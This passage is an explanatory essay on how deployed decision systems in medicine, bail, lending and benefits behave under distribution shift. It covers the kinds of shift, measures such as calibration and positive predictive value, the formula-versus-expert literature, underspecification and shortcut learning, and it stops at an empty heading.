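# How deployed decision algorithms behave under new conditions: predictable or unpredictable?

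## Decision systems, new conditions and three meanings of predictability

A decision system is software whose output decides, or helps an official or professional decide, what happens to a person or a case. Hospitals, courts, banks and public agencies all use such systems. One scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others score defendants or loan applicants, or work out what a benefit claimant should receive. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, now runs an AI-driven prior authorization scheme, in which a treatment needs approval before the insurer will pay for it. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes faults in that scheme, using records that a digital-rights group sued the government to get.

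Such software tends to stay in use for years, while patients grow older, the economy changes, laws change and organisations replace their record-keeping systems. People disagree about whether the software's behaviour under these new conditions is predictable, partly because "predictable" has several meanings.

### Three kinds of decision system

A fixed program follows rules that people wrote out. A benefits calculator, for example, subtracts an allowance from a claimant's monthly income and cuts the payment by a set share of what remains. Anyone with the rules can redo the calculation by hand.

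A learned model follows a rule that its developers fitted to past data. Epic Systems, whose software holds more than 325 million patient records, supplies hospitals with several such models. One of them, the deterioration index, estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), Epic trains these models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to others, either unchanged or adjusted to local data.

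A language-model system is built around a large language model, which is a model trained on enormous quantities of text. The system reads both its instructions and the case material as text. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues give the example of a complaints router that sends each consumer's complaint to one of five departments. The router's operator can change what it does by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

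Much of the dispute concerns learned models, which developers fit to past cases. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) gives an example, using records of 21,877 stays in intensive care at one Boston hospital. The inputs for each stay, written x, were seven demographic entries and up to 181 kinds of laboratory result and vital sign from the first 24 hours. The outcome, written y, was whether the patient died in intensive care. The simplest model in the study, a logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting it means searching for the weights that bring those probabilities as close as possible to the past patients' actual outcomes. Random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks use more complicated rules, but developers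 also fit them to past cases.

A flexible enough model can match old cases by memorising them, so developers set some cases aside, fit the model on the rest, and measure its errors on the cases they set aside. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) calls this internal validation, because the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. External validation uses patients from a later period or another place. If the results satisfy them, the developers usually freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change. The FDA, the American medical regulator, uses the term "locked" in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* for an algorithm that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with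 use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after release, so the same patient data could get one score in March and another in June.

A held-out test estimates only how a model will do on more cases from the same pool. The public version of the Boston database conceals the real dates of care, so earlier researchers had shuffled all the years together before splitting the data, and their test patients came from the same years as their training patients. That design could not show how a model built on one year's patients would do on the next year's. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) makes the more general point that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are useful for a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in settings that change.

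### Repeatability, foreseeable output and foreseeable performance

A system is repeatable if it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Its output is foreseeable if a person can say in advance what it will do with a given new input. Its performance is foreseeable if a person can say in advance how often it will be right in a new setting.

Repeatability is by far the easiest of the three to secure, but it doesn't guarantee either of the others. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The definition comes from a standard for generating random-looking numbers. Anyone who has the starting value can reproduce a generator's output, but the generators are designed so that nobody without it can guess the next number. A frozen random forest is also repeatable, but a nurse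 who knows a patient's chart by heart still cannot say what score it will produce without running it. She also cannot tell from the rule alone how often its scores will be right at the hospital across town.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*. On their account, an outcome is predictable if people could foresee it when they deployed the system, whether or not it follows logically from how the system works.

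Foreseeable output does not guarantee foreseeable performance either. Zhou and colleagues imagine a router that sends every complaint to the fourth department, where 15% of complaints belong. Its output is always known in advance, and it is right 15% of the time. If a product recall doubled that department's share of complaints, the router's accuracy would double to 30%. Nobody could have foreseen this by studying the program, because the change is in the complaints it receives. People also often manage well with foreseeable performance alone. A passenger in a self-driving car, another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, does not need to foresee each turn of the wheel, only whether the car will arrive safely under tonight's conditions.

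None of the three properties is the same as performing well. Zhou and colleagues observe that a router that always picks a wrong department is exactly as predictable as one that always picks the right one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out whole tasks, measures consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p, and computing (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds on half its attempts scores 0. The study uses "predictability" for a separate property, whether the agent's stated confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right. That could help make performance foreseeable, though it relies on the agent's own reports. Language-model systems, many of which choose each next word partly at random, may lack even repeatability. A review, *Reliability Engineering for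 AI Systems* (2026), also distinguishes robustness, which is how much performance changes when someone paraphrases the request, alters its format or breaks a tool the system depends on.

### How to measure whether a system is right

Predicting performance requires a way to measure it. Many decision systems produce a score, and the user sets a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get an alert. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who do not get one. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. A doctor who has just received an alert cares mostly about positive predictive value. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends on how common the condition is.

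Two further measures, discrimination and calibration, use the scores directly and need no threshold. Discrimination is the ability to rank people correctly. It is usually measured by the AUROC (also called the c-statistic), the chance that the model ranks a random person who has the condition above a random person who does not; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the condition. Statisticians often summarise one aspect of calibration with the calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Van Calster and colleagues report that one model of death from Covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries,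 had a pooled slope of 0.50.

A model can keep its discrimination while its calibration fails. Doubling every predicted risk (supposing that none was above 50%) would not change the ranking of patients or the AUROC, but every probability would be wrong. This matters whenever a decision depends on the probability. If doctors offer a biopsy to men whose predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%, a model that overstates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies, however well it ranks the men.

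### How conditions change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. In the notation of *Shift Happens* (2021), it is a change in P(x, y), the joint probability of inputs and outcomes. This probability equals P(x) times P(y|x), the distribution of inputs times the probability of the outcome given the inputs. It also equals P(y) times P(x|y), the frequency of the outcome times the distribution of inputs among cases with that outcome. In each of the main forms of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the pair stays the same.

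In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital triage model whose introduction changes which patients come in. The mix of symptoms is new, but a given set of symptoms still indicates the same illnesses. Performance can still change, because the new mix may include more cases that were always hard or that were rare in the training data. Less variety among patients is enough to lower discrimination, since similar patients are harder to rank. In a study of 104 cardiovascular models, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, the median AUROC was 0.76 on the development data and 0.64 on new patients, and greater uniformity among the new patients explained about a third of the drop.

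In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x|y), does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on X-rays from the previous year, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. In January the detector flags 5% of patients, because an outbreak has made pneumonia more common, though it looks the same on an X-ray. The chance of pneumonia given a cough, P(y|x), has also risen, so label shift can look like a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. The difference is that, under label shift, anyone who knows the new P(y) can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the new P(y|x) from the old one.

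There is no such formula for concept shift, where P(y|x) itself changes for reasons beyond the frequency of the outcome. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model of Covid-19 deaths trained before vaccination, which would badly overstate the risk for vaccinated patients. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) cites a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example.

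EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died, against an average prediction of 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The predictions rose because surgeons were operating on older and sicker people, which is a change in P(x). The death rate fell anyway, so patients with the same inputs must, on the whole, have become less likely to die, which is a change in P(y|x). Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably account for much of that change. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the model had come to overstate risk nearly threefold.

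As EuroSCORE suggests, real shifts are usually mixtures, and a fall in accuracy is not enough to identify its cause. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model to predict from census data whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where the training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the types that were already hard to classify, or types that hardly occur in West Virginia, or the same types of people with different chances of employment. Reweighting the old data may be enough in the first case, while the last may call for new data or new inputs. Until outcomes from the new setting arrive, the analyst has to make some assumption about which factor stayed the same. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot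 separate label shift from covariate shift in the setting it studies.

Sometimes the way data are recorded changes while the people stay the same. In 2008 the Boston hospital replaced its intensive-care record system. Heart rate moved from field 211 to field 220045, and every other measurement also moved to a new field. A model that looked for field 211 no longer found any heart rates. Nestor and colleagues found that a random forest's AUROC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29, which is most of the difference between a good model and random guessing. When they grouped the 181 raw fields into 68 clinical categories, so that both codes counted as heart rate, the largest fall was 0.06. A model can keep producing scores even when a field is empty. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four frozen clinical systems after deployment and found that their decline was more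 closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients.

A field can also remain in the data while its meaning changes. In one study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of the variation in recorded use of hormonal therapy came from which clinician had asked the question, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* suggests that diagnosis codes assigned at discharge are more exposed to changes in coding policy than diagnoses computed from laboratory values. The pandemic also introduced new codes, and models trained on the earlier ones got worse from 2020 onwards, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*.

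### One rule at two prevalences

Label shift is the form of change whose effects are easiest to calculate. For example, a frozen score whose threshold gives a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 might be applied to 10,000 people, first where 7% have the condition and then where 2% do.

| | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alerts (60% of them) | 420 | 120 |
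| People without the condition | 9,300 | 9,800 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 930 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 1,100 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 11% |

The rule is the same in both columns, and any given patient would get the same score in either place. Yet the share of alerts worth acting on has fallen by about two thirds. Staff who used to find one real case in every three alerts now find one in nine, and may well conclude that the software has broken. The general formula, with π for prevalence, is

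positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The fall could have been calculated from the new prevalence before the system was switched on, provided that sensitivity and specificity carried over. Lipton and colleagues prove that they do under pure label shift, where prevalence changes but sick and healthy people each look as they did before. A fixed rule's output depends only on its inputs, so it flags the same share of each group. The AUROC therefore stays the same too. The predicted probabilities do need correcting, which can be done with Bayes' theorem. For example, a patient whose calibrated risk was 30% in the first population has a risk of about 10% in the second.

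A hospital could also use this reasoning in reverse to estimate prevalence from the alert rate, before any diagnoses came back. With these figures, the share of people who trigger an alert is 0.10 + 0.50π, so an alert rate of 11% implies a prevalence of 2%. Lipton and colleagues base their method for estimating label shift on this idea.

Patel and colleagues list a test of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan with a sensitivity of 0.33, a specificity of 0.83 and a prevalence of 6.6%. The formula gives a positive predictive value of 12%, which matches the test's result because all four numbers describe the same patients. A forecast applies sensitivity and specificity from one group of patients to another, so it depends on the assumption that they stay the same. Suppose that, in the earlier example, prevalence fell to 2% because doctors had begun to catch the obvious cases sooner,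 and sensitivity dropped to 0.40 because the remaining cases were milder. Then 80 of 1,060 alerts would be right, which is under 8% rather than the 11% calculated above.

### Three views

On the first view, decision systems are dependable because they apply the same rule to every case, and people can measure and correct any error in the rule. On the second, learned models respond to new conditions in ways nobody can foresee, because training can produce many models that pass the same tests but behave differently elsewhere. On the third, the danger is that a system keeps applying a fixed rule exactly as designed in circumstances its makers never considered, where a person might have stopped.

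## The view that algorithms are dependable

People who call decision systems dependable usually compare them with officials and professionals, who get tired, differ in strictness, and often cannot explain how they reached a decision. A fixed rule works the same way on Monday morning and Friday afternoon. If two claimants have the same income, rent and number of children, a benefits calculator gives the same amount for both, whichever office they apply to. An agency can test the rule on thousands of past or invented cases before it affects anybody, which would be impractical with a judge. If somebody finds a mistake, one correction applies to every later case.

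These advantages come mostly from repeatability, and fixed programs and frozen models have them. Many people who hold this view also make the stronger claim that formulas are right more often than experts. Researchers have been collecting evidence on this claim since the 1920s.

### Formulas against expert judgment

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. To predict how each would do on parole, he took 21 facts about them, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl know of no earlier comparison of this kind (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective,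 Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He scored one of them for the experts, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In a typical example from 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students, and so did an equation with two inputs, an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of these, as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

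By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a formula, in areas including medical diagnosis, parole, job training and business bankruptcy. They counted a study for one side only if the difference in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the experts. The experts had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less. The 8 exceptions had no field or profession in common, and experience made little or no difference to how well the experts did against the formula.

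Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the formulas' average advantage over clinical judgment at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies. So formulas rarely do worse than clinical judgment, but they often do only about as well. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper, which is a good reason to use one but has nothing to do with accuracy. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

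The psychologist Robyn Dawes and others showed that a formula's exact weights make surprisingly little difference. Equal weights do remarkably well, and Grove and Meehl report that randomly scrambled ones do too. This is because useful inputs tend to correlate with one another. For example, if two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.5, a formula that adds them and one that counts the first input double will produce scores with a correlation of 4.5/√21, or about 0.98. The two formulas rank people in nearly the same order. A formula whose weights are somewhat wrong for a new clinic may therefore still rank that clinic's patients well. Grove and Meehl add that when the best weights for two populations differ considerably, equal weights usually transfer better than either population's own.

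This reassurance applies to discrimination but not to calibration, since a sum of equally weighted inputs is not a probability until someone has compared it with outcomes. It also requires that the model still receives each input and that each input still relates to the outcome in the same direction. Equal weights would not have helped the Boston models that stopped receiving heart rate data when the hospital changed its record system. Grove and Meehl also acknowledge that two formulas can differ appreciably in accuracy even when their scores are highly correlated.

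### Noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave the argument a new emphasis in their 2021 book *Noise*, which is about unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Kahneman's interest in the subject began with an experiment at an insurance company, which he described in an interview reposted by the blog Thingfinder (2018). The experimenters wrote realistic cases like those the company's specialists saw every day, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. About 50 underwriters, the employees who set premiums, read a case and put a dollar value on it. The experimenters measured noise as the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two premiums. If one said $8,000 and the other $14,000, the difference would be $6,000, the average $11,000 and the result 55%.

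Executives at an insurance company expected two professionals' assessments of the same case to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for the claims adjusters who decide how much to pay out, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise*. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The errors did not cancel out, because high quotes drove customers away and low quotes lost money on the contracts.

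The experiment compared the underwriters only with each other, so it did not measure how wrong they were. But disagreement does set a minimum for the error, because if two people price the same risk $6,000 apart, at least one of them is wrong by $3,000 or more.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish several kinds of noise. Some judges are harsher than others on average (level noise). People also respond differently to particular cases (pattern noise), and a radiologist may read the same mammogram differently on another day (occasion noise). A frozen rule removes occasion noise because it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. It removes the other kinds only if everyone uses the same rule in the same way. If a hospital group let each ward choose its own alert threshold, level noise would return.

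Written rules can reduce noise without any software. In the 1970s, researchers found that American judges gave widely different sentences for similar crimes. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to set mandatory sentencing ranges, and the disparity fell significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and the disparity doubled.

### The New York bail study

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant should go home or wait in jail until trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on information that judges had at the hearing, such as the current charge and criminal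 record. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not come back to court, so "crime" in the main results means failure to appear.

The researchers could see what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. A judge may have jailed someone because of something that never entered the records, such as his behavior in court. If the model would have released him, nobody can check whether releasing him would have been a mistake.

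The researchers could get round this because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose that two judges each hear 100 similar defendants, and that the lenient one releases 90 and the strict one 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour they know, and hypothetically jail the 10 whom the model rates riskiest. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. The model did much better in this kind of comparison. By using it, the strictest judges could have achieved a 75.8% larger reduction in crime with the same number of people in jail.

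A broader simulation let the model decide every case, which meant estimating what the jailed defendants would have done. In this simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges might reasonably care about things other than failure to appear, so the researchers also checked violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the model could reduce both while keeping its other gains.

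In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein reports that the judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and that 56.3% of those released failed to return. He attributes much of this to what he calls current offense bias, in which judges treated high-risk people as safe when the latest charge was minor and low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. Not all judges made these errors, however. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes his later work on New York judges.

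A simulation replaces past decisions and leaves everything else as it was. In a real court, the judge would see the model's output and could ignore it. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. Some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others. Researchers could not have learned this from old case files, nor can they use those files to learn how police, prosecutors or defendants would adapt. The simulation tested the model on defendants from the same city and years as its training data, so it is evidence that the model would have done better than those judges at the time, but much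 weaker evidence about later years.

### A modest gain over a fallible alternative

Sunstein has continued to argue for algorithms. In passages that Conversable Economist quotes from Sunstein (2023), *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, he reports that in the median study formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. Over a million cases, the formulas would make 50,000 fewer mistakes, which is well worth having, but any one person would notice little difference. He also cites work on bail in which the algorithm beat 90% of judges and lost to the best 10%, apparently because those judges used information that the algorithm lacked.

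Some outcomes are hard to predict with any method. In a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received detailed data on thousands of children from birth to age nine and tried to predict how the children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. No team did well, and for single events, such as whether a parent had lost a job, the best predictions were only slightly better than chance. The teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, so agreement between models is poor evidence that any of them is right. Sunstein says algorithms may fail to foresee shocks such as a pandemic and whatever is happening locally at the moment, both of which are common ways for conditions to change. He thinks people on the spot may sometimes do better because they have local knowledge.

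His more recent article with Lucia Reisch, *In Praise of Computation* (2025), extends the argument to health, safety and environmental risks. The argument is still based on the claim that algorithms show no noise and are often free of cognitive biases.

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on algorithms, if the word covers the workings of officials' brains and the procedures of agencies, courts and legislatures. Officials forget things, get tired and have racial prejudices. Committees fall into groupthink, and some members leave the work to others. Nobody can fully inspect these processes. On this argument, critics who object that a learned model is opaque or may fail in new conditions have to show that the people it would replace are any better.

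The comparison is fair, and it also applies to change over time. Clinic staff leave and are replaced by people who trained elsewhere, under supervisors with different ideas. Grove and Meehl point out that the "subjective equation" in each practitioner's head may transfer to new patients less well than a written one. Human decisions can also change abruptly when an institution does, as American sentencing did after 2005. Still, Coglianese and Lai do not conclude that software is generally better. They want officials to decide case by case, asking whether the task meets the basic conditions for machine learning to work and whether the system would demonstrably improve on current practice.

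### One mistake in every case

Repeatability removes random scatter and leaves shared error untouched. A standard formula separates the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that caseworkers overpay claimants by $5 on average, with a standard deviation of $20. Their mean squared error is 25 + 400 = 425. A program that overpays everyone by exactly $5 scores 25, which is far better. A program that gets every payment wrong by $25 scores 625, which is worse than the caseworkers, although it is perfectly consistent.

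Shared errors also add up. If 10,000 payments have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of $20, the total will typically be wrong by about $2,000. If a program instead underpays each of the 10,000 claimants by $20, the total is wrong by $200,000. The program also underpays the same claimants every month, whereas a claimant who meets a careless caseworker in March may meet a careful one in April. A learned model's errors are less uniform, but it will repeat a mistake about one type of person for everyone of that type.

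People who hold this view reply that a shared error is easier to find and fix. An auditor who recalculates a handful of payments will see that each is $20 short. She can also change one entry in a test case and see how the output changes, which is hard to do with a person. Once she has found the fault, a programmer can correct it for all future claimants. Getting hundreds of caseworkers to change their habits takes far longer, and some will not change.

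This reply seems right for a benefits calculator, whose correct answers anyone can work out from the law. It is weaker where an error prevents people from seeing the evidence against it. If a bail model wrongly rates some type of defendant as dangerous and the court jails them all, no one sees that they would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues could check the judges' decisions only because lenient judges had released people whom strict ones would have jailed. A single rule applied to everyone would end that variation and leave researchers without a way to test the rule.

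The recorded outcome may also be faulty. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination when discrimination has affected their inputs or the outcome they predict. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests can look accurate on every test while overstating that group's offending. Sunstein still thinks that properly constructed algorithms hold great promise for reducing discrimination. Mills (2023) critiques Sunstein in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, granting that his theoretical position largely holds but arguing that avoiding misuse depends on empirical and technical matters.

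### Formulas away from home

Most comparisons between formulas and experts tested the formula on people much like those it was built on. Clinicians have long objected that a published formula may not apply to their own patients. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies around the world, and it loses 10% in a new clinic, it is still more accurate. They know of no evidence that the loss is usually large enough to cancel the advantage, and they see no reason to assume that the clinic's own staff are unusually good.

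Whether a formula still beats clinicians under new conditions depends on the size of its lead. Sunstein gives median figures of 73% for the formula and 68% for clinicians, so a loss of 10 percentage points would put the formula below the clinicians, at 63%. Grove and Meehl also assume that the clinic has no positive reason to think its patients are very different from those in the earlier studies. A pandemic, a new treatment or a change of record system gives the clinic such a reason.

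Proponents suggest that doubters validate the formula locally. A trainee or a clerk can record its hits and misses during ordinary work, and after a few hundred cases the clinic will know how well it does. This is sensible and takes little extra work, but a few hundred cases give only a rough estimate. With 400 cases and a true accuracy of 73%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The tally would probably reveal a 10-point fall in accuracy, but it could easily miss a fall of 3 or 4 points, which would remove most of the formula's usual lead.

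## The view that learned models behave unpredictably

A clerk can tally a formula's hits and misses in a clinic only after the clinic has started using it. People who hold the second view think there is often no earlier way to find out how well a learned model will work there. If a model is right about 90% of 10,000 held-out cases, its average accuracy on further cases from the same source is almost certainly between 89% and 91%. But this implies nothing about its accuracy on photographs from a new type of camera, or at a hospital that has changed the hour of its blood tests.

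On this view, a high test score is poor evidence of what a model has learned, so it gives little reason to expect the model to cope with even a modest change in conditions.

### Many rules that pass the same test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest statement of this argument. A training procedure picks a predictor from some class, such as all neural networks with a given layout. Developers use held-out cases to estimate the predictor's risk, which is its expected error on cases from the training distribution. The procedure is underspecified if many predictors in the class have close to the lowest available risk but behave differently from one another outside the training distribution. Because the procedure selects on risk alone, its choice among these predictors is arbitrary and may depend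 on the random seed, a number that determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training cases.

Suppose, for example, that two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal in the training data, and that the outcome y equals x1. Every predictor of the form w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 is then perfect, so they all score the same on any held-out test from the same source. After deployment, the two inputs become independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, while y still equals x1. The error on any case is (1 − w)(x2 − x1), and since x2 − x1 has a variance of 2, the mean squared error is 2(1 − w)².

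| Weight on x1 (w) | Error in training | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who ignored both inputs and always predicted 0 would have an error of 1, so the last predictor is worse than useless.

The seed matters because gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the error. As long as x1 and x2 are equal, each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A run that starts with weights of 0.6 and 0 ends at 0.8 and 0.2, and has an error of 0.08 in use. A run that starts with 0 and 0.6 ends at 0.2 and 0.8, and has an error of 1.28.

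The finding that a formula's exact weights hardly matter depends on the inputs being correlated. New conditions can break that correlation, so the finding may not hold under them.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the wrong cue is the best one in the training data. If a faulty sensor blurred x1 during training while x2 matched the outcome exactly, every run would put all its weight on x2. If someone then repaired the sensor and x2 became independent of the outcome, every run would have the same error of 2. A person who understood how the data came about could foresee that. With underspecification, even a person who knew everything about the data could not tell which member of F* the developers had obtained.

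### Changing only the seed

To find out how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, usually changing only the seed. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that held-out data cannot. In the table, the photo classifiers name the object in a picture, and their stress test uses degraded pictures. The language models rate how similar two sentences are or work out whom a pronoun refers to. The stress test for these models measures how closely their answers follow the actual share of women in each occupation, which is irrelevant to both tasks.

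| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 photo classifiers | 75.9% correct (standard deviation 0.1 points) | Pixelated photos: 19.7% correct (standard deviation 2.4 points) |
| 30 larger photo classifiers, pretrained on far more images | 86.2% correct (standard deviation 0.1 points) | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct (standard deviation 1.9 points) |
| 100 models rating sentence similarity | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with share of women in the job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
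| 100 models resolving pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with share of women in the job: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The medical experiments are closer to real decision systems. One used ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies' AUROCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two copies had almost the same calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

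The evidence on skin types is weaker. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. But only one of the four skin types checked showed more variation than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03), and the researchers describe the result as exploratory.

The third medical experiment used records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train models that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and test sicker patients at other times too, so the hour of a test is a clue to how worried the staff are. The researchers trained 15 models, with five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Performance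 fell, and the models differed more from one another. When two models differed only in their seeds, most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or different moments than those that changed in the other. If a hospital changed when it took blood samples, it would probably get a new set of errors, and which patients they affected would depend partly on the seed.

These results are stronger evidence that a model's individual outputs are unpredictable than that its overall performance is. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the first group of photo classifiers by about 56 percentage points on average, far more than the copies differed from one another. Anyone who had tested a few copies on pixelated photos could have predicted the next copy's accuracy to within about 5 points. Other evidence also suggests that accuracy often falls in a regular way. On ObjectNet, a set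 of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies were all about 26% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Yet two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% on the ordinary test.

### Shortcuts

A model's errors in new conditions often come from a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on an accessible cue that does not represent the intended clinical relation and that fails when removed or reversed. The data may contain such a cue without the model using it, so finding one does not prove that the model relies on it.

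In a well-known example, a model can learn to associate surgical ink with skin cancer, because doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole and the ink appears in training photographs. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes the effect on a model meant to tell harmless moles from melanomas. The model rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when markings appeared beside them, and its specificity fell significantly. Models that look for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, can also learn to use the ECG cables visible in chest X-rays, according to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025).

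D'Amour and colleagues classify the ink marks as a structural failure. The doctor who drew them may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use the ink. If a clinic runs the model before any doctor has examined the patient, the model has no ink marks to use. Other shortcuts are not needed for accuracy. The language models in the table above could do their tasks well with or without a strong link between jobs and gender, and the seed helped determine how strong the link became.

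### Different decisions for the same person

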